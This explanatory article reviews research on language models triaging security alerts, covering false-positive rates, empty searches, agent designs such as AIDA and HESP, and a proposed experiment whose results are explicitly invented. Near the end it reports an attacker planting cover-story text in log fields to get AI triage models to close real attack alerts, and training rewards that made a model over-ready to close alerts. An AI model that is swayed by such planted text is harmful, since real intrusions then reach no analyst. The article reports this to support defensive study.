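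| Model | TII-SSRC-23: attacks recognised (of 50) | TII-SSRC-23: false positives recognised (of 50) | CIC-IDS2017: attacks recognised (of 5) | CIC-IDS2017: false positives recognised (of 30) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 48 | 50 | 4 | 30 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 50 | 46 | 4 | 27 |
| DeepSeek-Reasoner | 47 | 42 | 4 | 26 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 43 | 32 | 4 | 14 |

GPT-5 recognised all 80 false positives, so a capable model can reject an alert's claim when it is given the traffic. GPT-5's only errors were dismissing three real attacks. GPT-4o-mini accepted 34 of the 80 false positives, but it accepted a larger share of the real attacks (47 of 55), which suggests that it made some use of the evidence.

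The test counted an alert as a true positive if it matched attack traffic of any kind, so it does not quite measure whether the event in the label happened. For example, a "TCP portscan" label on a password-guessing attack would have counted as true. The test also did not include runs of the same captures without the alerts, so we can't tell how many of GPT-4o-mini's errors the labels caused.

People also make mistakes in triage. *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?* (2026) describes a field study in which 12 employees of a security operations centre judged real alarms from their own workplace. They were right 83% of the time but could rarely give a correct justification.

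### How many alerts are false

*99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 people who work in security operations centres and interviewed 21. It confirmed that false positives are very common, though the 99% in its title is not a measured rate. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) collected and analysed the alerts of a working centre. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) cites that work in stating that analysts process tens of thousands of alerts a day, of which a negligible fraction are confirmed compromises.

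Suppose a centre receives 10,000 alerts a day and 1% are real attacks. At its error rates in the triage test, GPT-4o-mini would confirm about 85 of the 100 attacks and about 4,200 of the 9,900 false positives, so only 2% of the alerts it confirmed would be real. GPT-5 would do far better. It rejected all 80 false positives in the test, but a model that wrongly accepted 3.7% of false positives would still have about a 5% chance of doing the same, and it would confirm more than 350 false positives a day at this centre.

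These rates greatly strengthen the case for checking. In the earlier constructed example, even a rather poor checker broke even when one assumption in three was false. If most alerts are false, assumptions based on them are false far more often than that. This applies only to alerts that nobody has investigated.

However, a question about a false positive can still have a true presupposition. Alahmadi and colleagues' interviewees attributed most false positives to "benign triggers", which are correct alarms with a legitimate explanation. If the company's own vulnerability scanner sets off a port scan alert, "What is the IP responsible for conducting the port scan activity?" has a true answer, but "Which address did the attacker use?" has none because there was no attacker. Counting SYN packets would confirm the scan but not show whether anyone had authorised it. The analyst has to find that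 out from a maintenance schedule or a change ticket.

Organisations also label alerts differently, so no single false-positive rate applies everywhere. Liu and Wang (2026), in *HESP*, examined 707,108 real incidents from 5,340 organisations, each graded as a true positive, a benign positive or a false positive. Several large organisations gave every incident the same grade. Knowing only which organisation graded an incident provides about two-thirds of the information needed to predict the grade (1.03 of 1.50 bits).

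Rare attacks are also harder for people to spot. *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate* (2023) reviews earlier work in which people became worse at detecting malicious emails as the emails became rarer. In another experiment, participants trained on alarms that were real 52% of the time later caught more attacks and raised fewer false alarms than those trained on alarms that were real 12% of the time.

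### When a search finds nothing

If only 1% of alerts are real attacks, an agent that dismisses every alert is right 99% of the time but misses every attack. A test of an investigation agent therefore has to count missed attacks separately from overall accuracy.

Tsegai and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 on 1,247 alerts from four days of recorded logs, 225 of them related to an attack. SIABENCH gives the model the relevant capture, but here GPT-4.1 had to search the logs for evidence. The team tried five common ways of organising the model's work, from a single pass with a few searches to repeated investigations followed by a vote. All five missed at least 40% of the attack alerts.

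Across the five methods, 211 of the 602 misses came from investigations that had retrieved no records. When GPT-4.1 chose each search after seeing the last result, it dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts if no search had returned any records, and 30.3% if at least one had. With the single-pass method, the figures were 80.0% and 27.6%. The alerts with empty searches may have been harder, so the comparison doesn't prove that the empty results caused the dismissals.

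How much an empty result should count depends on how likely the search was to find the event:

odds of a scan after the search = odds before × *p*(nothing found | scan) / *p*(nothing found | no scan)

Suppose the odds of a scan are 1 to 4, a probability of 20%, and the search never reports a scan that isn't there. If the search detects 90% of real scans, an empty result lowers the odds to 1 to 40, or about 2%. If it detects only 20%, the odds fall to 1 to 5, or about 17%. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's search could not have found the PHP address, so its empty result should not have changed the odds.

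An investigator can estimate how often a search detects scans by running it on captures that contain known scans. The SYN filter would find an ordinary TCP scan but miss a UDP scan, because UDP has no SYN packets. A report of "no scan found" should therefore state which kinds of scan the search covered.

Asking GPT-4.1 to review its own work made its verdicts less accurate overall. In one method, it criticised and revised its verdicts, changing 95 of them. 16 of those changes corrected errors, and 79 made correct verdicts wrong. In a second method, it wrote and answered checking questions, which corrected 25 verdicts and made 132 correct ones wrong. Most of the changes in the first method came without any new records, so the model was mainly reinterpreting evidence it already had.

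### A separate challenge to the verdict

Tsegai and colleagues then designed an agent system, AIDA, in which one model must commit to a verdict before another challenges it. An investigating agent searches the logs, classifies the alert as an attack or a false positive, and cites its evidence. A challenger receives the verdict and the evidence, but not the investigator's reasoning, and looks for contradictions or missing information. A judge then decides or requests another round of searches.

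To close an alert, the judge needs either evidence of a harmless explanation or an investigation thorough enough to justify closing it. An empty search alone is not enough. In its records, the system also distinguishes a search that failed to run from one that ran and found nothing. Analysts can easily lose this distinction in a summary.

In one case, the investigator found seven successful logins to one account from the same internal address within three minutes, and called this an attack. The challenger pointed out that there were no failed or external logins, and that an email program reconnecting would look the same. The judge correctly closed the alert.

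AIDA missed 7 of the 225 attack alerts, while the best of the five earlier methods missed 91. AIDA sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, close to the minimum, since 18.0% were related to the attack.

The challenge probably had little to do with the drop in missed attacks. In all 31 verdicts that the judge overturned, the investigator had mistaken a harmless alert for an attack. On a subset of 300 alerts, the investigator working alone recognised the same share of attacks as the full system while processing less than a fifth as much text. The challenger and judge together reduced the number of false alarms from about five to one, but the overall improvement was too small to rule out chance. The searching changed more, with an empty search in only ten of AIDA's attack investigations, compared with at least 97 for each earlier method. Some of the gain may also come from tuning, because the team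 adjusted AIDA's instructions using 170 other alerts from the same four days.

AIDA missed all three alerts about service scanning, the category closest to port scanning, though three cases are too few to estimate a rate. In a second set of logs, it missed one attack because the investigator searched for a web address that appeared only once in a long series of requests. The search returned only the original alert. A separate challenger can catch bad reasoning but can't supply records that were never retrieved, and in this case both the challenger and the judge accepted the incomplete evidence.

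### Choosing what to query and when to stop

In Liu and Wang's system, HESP, a controller directs the search instead of the model. The controller is an ordinary program that keeps a list of possible explanations with a probability for each. The model can propose queries, but the controller chooses which to run and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. It can end the investigation when one explanation reaches 80% and at least one current observation supports it.

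The controller prefers queries that are likely to reduce its uncertainty the most for their cost. It measures uncertainty as entropy, *H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*, and calculates

expected gain = *H* before the query − average *H* after it.

For example, suppose a port scan alert has three equally likely explanations, so *H* is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, and each query has a predictable result under each explanation.

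| Query | Hostile scan | Authorised scan | False alarm | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which machine sent the most data? | Web server | Web server | Web server | 0 bits |
| How many ports did each source try? | Many | Many | Few | 0.92 bits |
| Is there a change ticket for a scan? | No | Yes | No | 0.92 bits |

Counting ports has a one-in-three chance of identifying the right explanation. Otherwise it leaves two equally likely explanations, which is 1 bit of uncertainty, so the average uncertainty afterwards is 0.67 bits. Looking for a change ticket would then distinguish the hostile scan from the authorised one. Asking about data volume does not reduce the uncertainty, because the answer is the same under all three explanations.

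Liu and Wang tested HESP in a simulated environment where each alert had one of eight causes, including an authorised scan and a monitoring error. Qwen2.5-7B reached a verified verdict in 12.5% of cases when it chose its own queries and in every case when the controller chose them. Llama 3.1 8B requested another query in all 3,389 of its decisions, even when no permitted query remained. Letting the controller end the investigation raised its score from zero to 91.7%.

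Larger models did reach verdicts, but two of them dismissed 25% and 37% of the incidents that needed action as benign. Those rates fell to 4% and 2% when the models could also see the controller's list of explanations and probabilities, although they still chose their own queries. This is encouraging for port scans, because a list that includes "false alarm" and "authorised scan" shows both possibilities to a model that might otherwise assume an attack.

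The controller also scored 91.7% without a language model, so this was largely a test of the procedure. Its probabilities came from practice runs in the same simulator, and most security teams have no such probabilities for their own networks. When the models were asked to estimate them, scores were only 7 to 38%. The procedure also can't find the right explanation unless it is on the list.

### Limiting which alerts a model can close

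Canale (2026), in *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, studied what happens when the model is wrong. He simulated a large technology company's systems and had two Gemini models review alerts that other detection software had selected. They closed about 90% of the false-positive alerts. Gemini 4 also closed 21 of the 59 alerts that showed an attack, and the smaller flash-lite model closed 31. Some attacks had set off other alerts too, but 12 to 17 of the 39 attacks the software had detected disappeared from the analysts' queue.

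Canale then put fixed limits on the model. Alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more, and certain rare and severe signals, went straight to analysts. The model could close any other alert only if it called the alert benign with a stated confidence of at least 0.9. He also improved the software that selects the alerts. In three simulated periods, Gemini 4 decided whether 25 of the 127 detected attacks reached analysts, and it missed none of them. False positives fell from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three new periods, it missed 4 of the 23 attacks that depended on its decision.

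The limits did not make the model much better at recognising attacks. In the first three periods, Gemini 4 still closed 109 alerts that showed attack activity, but each of those attacks had set off at least one other alert that stayed open. If a port scan set off only a single low-risk alert and the model closed it, no other alert would remain open for that attack.

Attackers can also supply false assumptions. Canale let a simulated attacker write text in fields it controlled, such as a command line, and retry after seeing the verdict. The most effective text was a cover story, such as a claim that the activity was "authorized by the SRE [site reliability engineering] team for a production hotfix". Among the attacks that flash-lite had not already closed, the attacker got 56% closed within eight attempts, or 30% with the limits on confidence and risk. Reassuring statements have a similar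 effect in code review. An instruction to ignore commands in the logs doesn't help, because a cover story is not a command. The investigator has to look for the authorisation somewhere the attacker can't write.

Training can make a model too ready to close alerts. Canale trained a small model by giving it 1 point for closing a false positive and 0 for sending it to review. The model lost 1 point for closing an attack and gained 0.5 for sending it to review. If the probability of an attack is *p*, closing the alert scores 1 − 2*p* on average and review scores 0.5*p*. Closing scores higher whenever *p* is below 0.4, so a model could learn to close an alert with a 39% chance of being an attack. Before this training, the model wrongly closed 36% of alerts about types of attack it had not seen. Afterwards it closed 43 to 86%, depending on the run. Canale suspects that the rewards caused the change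 but could not test this directly.

These systems were tested in different simulations, so their scores can't be compared, but a team could combine their methods. For a port scan alert, the controller could require a port count and a search for a change ticket, and the judge could keep the alert open if the only evidence for closing it was an empty search. Analysts could see every high-risk alert whatever the model concluded. Cost would limit how widely a team could do this. AIDA costs about 11 cents an alert, or roughly $1,100 a day for 10,000 alerts, whereas Canale's software passed the model only 85 alerts a day.

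### Questions from people with no logs

Most people who ask a chatbot about security have no packet capture or security operations centre. The question "How do I remove a hacker from my phone?" presupposes that a hacker has access to the phone. The user may have seen an unfamiliar login, or may only have noticed the battery draining quickly. A scammer may also have planted the assumption, through a web page with a false hacking alert and a number to call.

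*Learned, Lagged, LLM-splained* (Prakash, Lee and colleagues, 2024) collected 900 security questions that ordinary users might ask and assessed GPT-4's answers. Answers to "How do I...?" questions contained errors 31% of the time and left out important information 43% of the time. The most common fault, also found in Llama and Gemini, was invented or incomplete instructions for menus and settings. Those rates are probably out of date, but menus still change after a model's training ends. A link to the manufacturer's current instructions is therefore often safer than a list of steps from memory.

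Some of the advice came in the wrong order. The models suggested backing up data after an infection, which can copy the infected files, and downloading antivirus software after disconnecting from the internet. GPT-4 recommended revoking a security key after the user had lost it, when the user might no longer be able to get into the account. A model that accepts the user's assumption that there is a hacker should also give advice consistent with it. For example, if someone is watching the phone, the user should change their passwords from a different device.

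Prakash and colleagues also warn that the word "hacker" can hide the risk posed by people the user knows, such as an abusive partner, who may know the passcode and need no technical skill. Removing a monitoring app might alert that person and destroy evidence, so the model should find out whether the user could be in danger before explaining how to remove anything.

The model can't check the phone and hasn't seen evidence either way, so replying that there is no evidence of a hacker would be unhelpful. It can ask what the user noticed and whether anyone else has had the phone or knows the passcode. Meanwhile, it can suggest checking which devices have signed in to the user's main accounts, which is worthwhile whether or not there is a hacker and may show what happened. The model should recommend a factory reset only if there is a good reason, because a reset erases data the user may want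 and won't keep out someone who has the account password.

An analyst who asks about a port scan but can't share the capture needs similar help. The model can ask for the alert's full text, the firewall's connection records for that hour and the schedule of authorised scans. If an attack may be under way, it can suggest a step that is easy to undo, such as temporarily blocking new connections between the two machines.

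### An experiment with and without a scan

Recent models do well when the scan is real. GPT-5 correctly answered 90% of SIABENCH's reconnaissance questions, which include those about port scans, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 correctly answered all of them. But the benchmark doesn't measure how often they would name a scanner if there had been no scan, or whether the original wording would make that more likely.

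An experiment to test this would need matched pairs of packet captures. Researchers would copy a capture that contains a scan and remove the scan packets and the replies to them from the copy. CIC-IDS2017 would be a good source because it includes scans and labels the attack traffic. Both files should also contain ordinary traffic from the scanner, so that its address appears in each, and from other machines. The incident description must not mention a scan.

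Each model would then answer the presupposing question and the neutral question about both captures, in separate sessions. The researchers would count naming any address when there was no scan as a false attribution, and reporting no scan when there was one as a missed scan. They would count wrong addresses and "cannot tell" answers separately.

They would also record whether the model ran an existence check before answering. A command would count only if its output showed how many ports each source had tried, or something else that could reveal the lack of a scan. These are invented results for 100 pairs:

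| Capture | Question | Errors | Ran an existence check |
|---|---|---|---|
| No scan | Presupposing | 20 false attributions | 60 |
| No scan | Neutral | 8 false attributions | 85 |
| Scan | Presupposing | 2 missed scans | 60 |
| Scan | Neutral | 5 missed scans | 85 |

To test whether the difference between 20 and 8 could be due to chance, the researchers would look at the captures on which the two questions gave different results. Suppose the model made a false attribution only with the presupposing question on 14 captures and only with the neutral question on 2. If wording made no difference, each of these 16 captures would be equally likely to fall into either group, and a split at least this uneven would occur about 0.4% of the time.

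The neutral question prevents 12 false attributions in this example but causes three more missed scans. If half of real captures contained a scan, the neutral question would be the better choice unless a missed scan was more than four times as harmful as a false attribution. If only 10% contained one, that threshold would rise to 36 times.

The existence checks would help explain the difference, but comparing runs with and without a check could mislead, because a model may skip the check on captures that are harder for other reasons. A better test would be to repeat the experiment with a program that counts the ports and gives the model the count before either question. If false attributions then became equally rare with both wordings, a team could rely on the program and let analysts phrase their questions as they liked.

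The original pair of traces left two points open. Adding a question that presupposes a scan but also asks for the traffic that shows it would separate the effect of requesting evidence from that of removing the assumption. Running every test with and without an alert labelled "TCP portscan" would show the effect of the alert. The captures should include slow scans and busy servers whose replies resemble a scan, and each model should answer every question several times, because scores can vary widely between runs.
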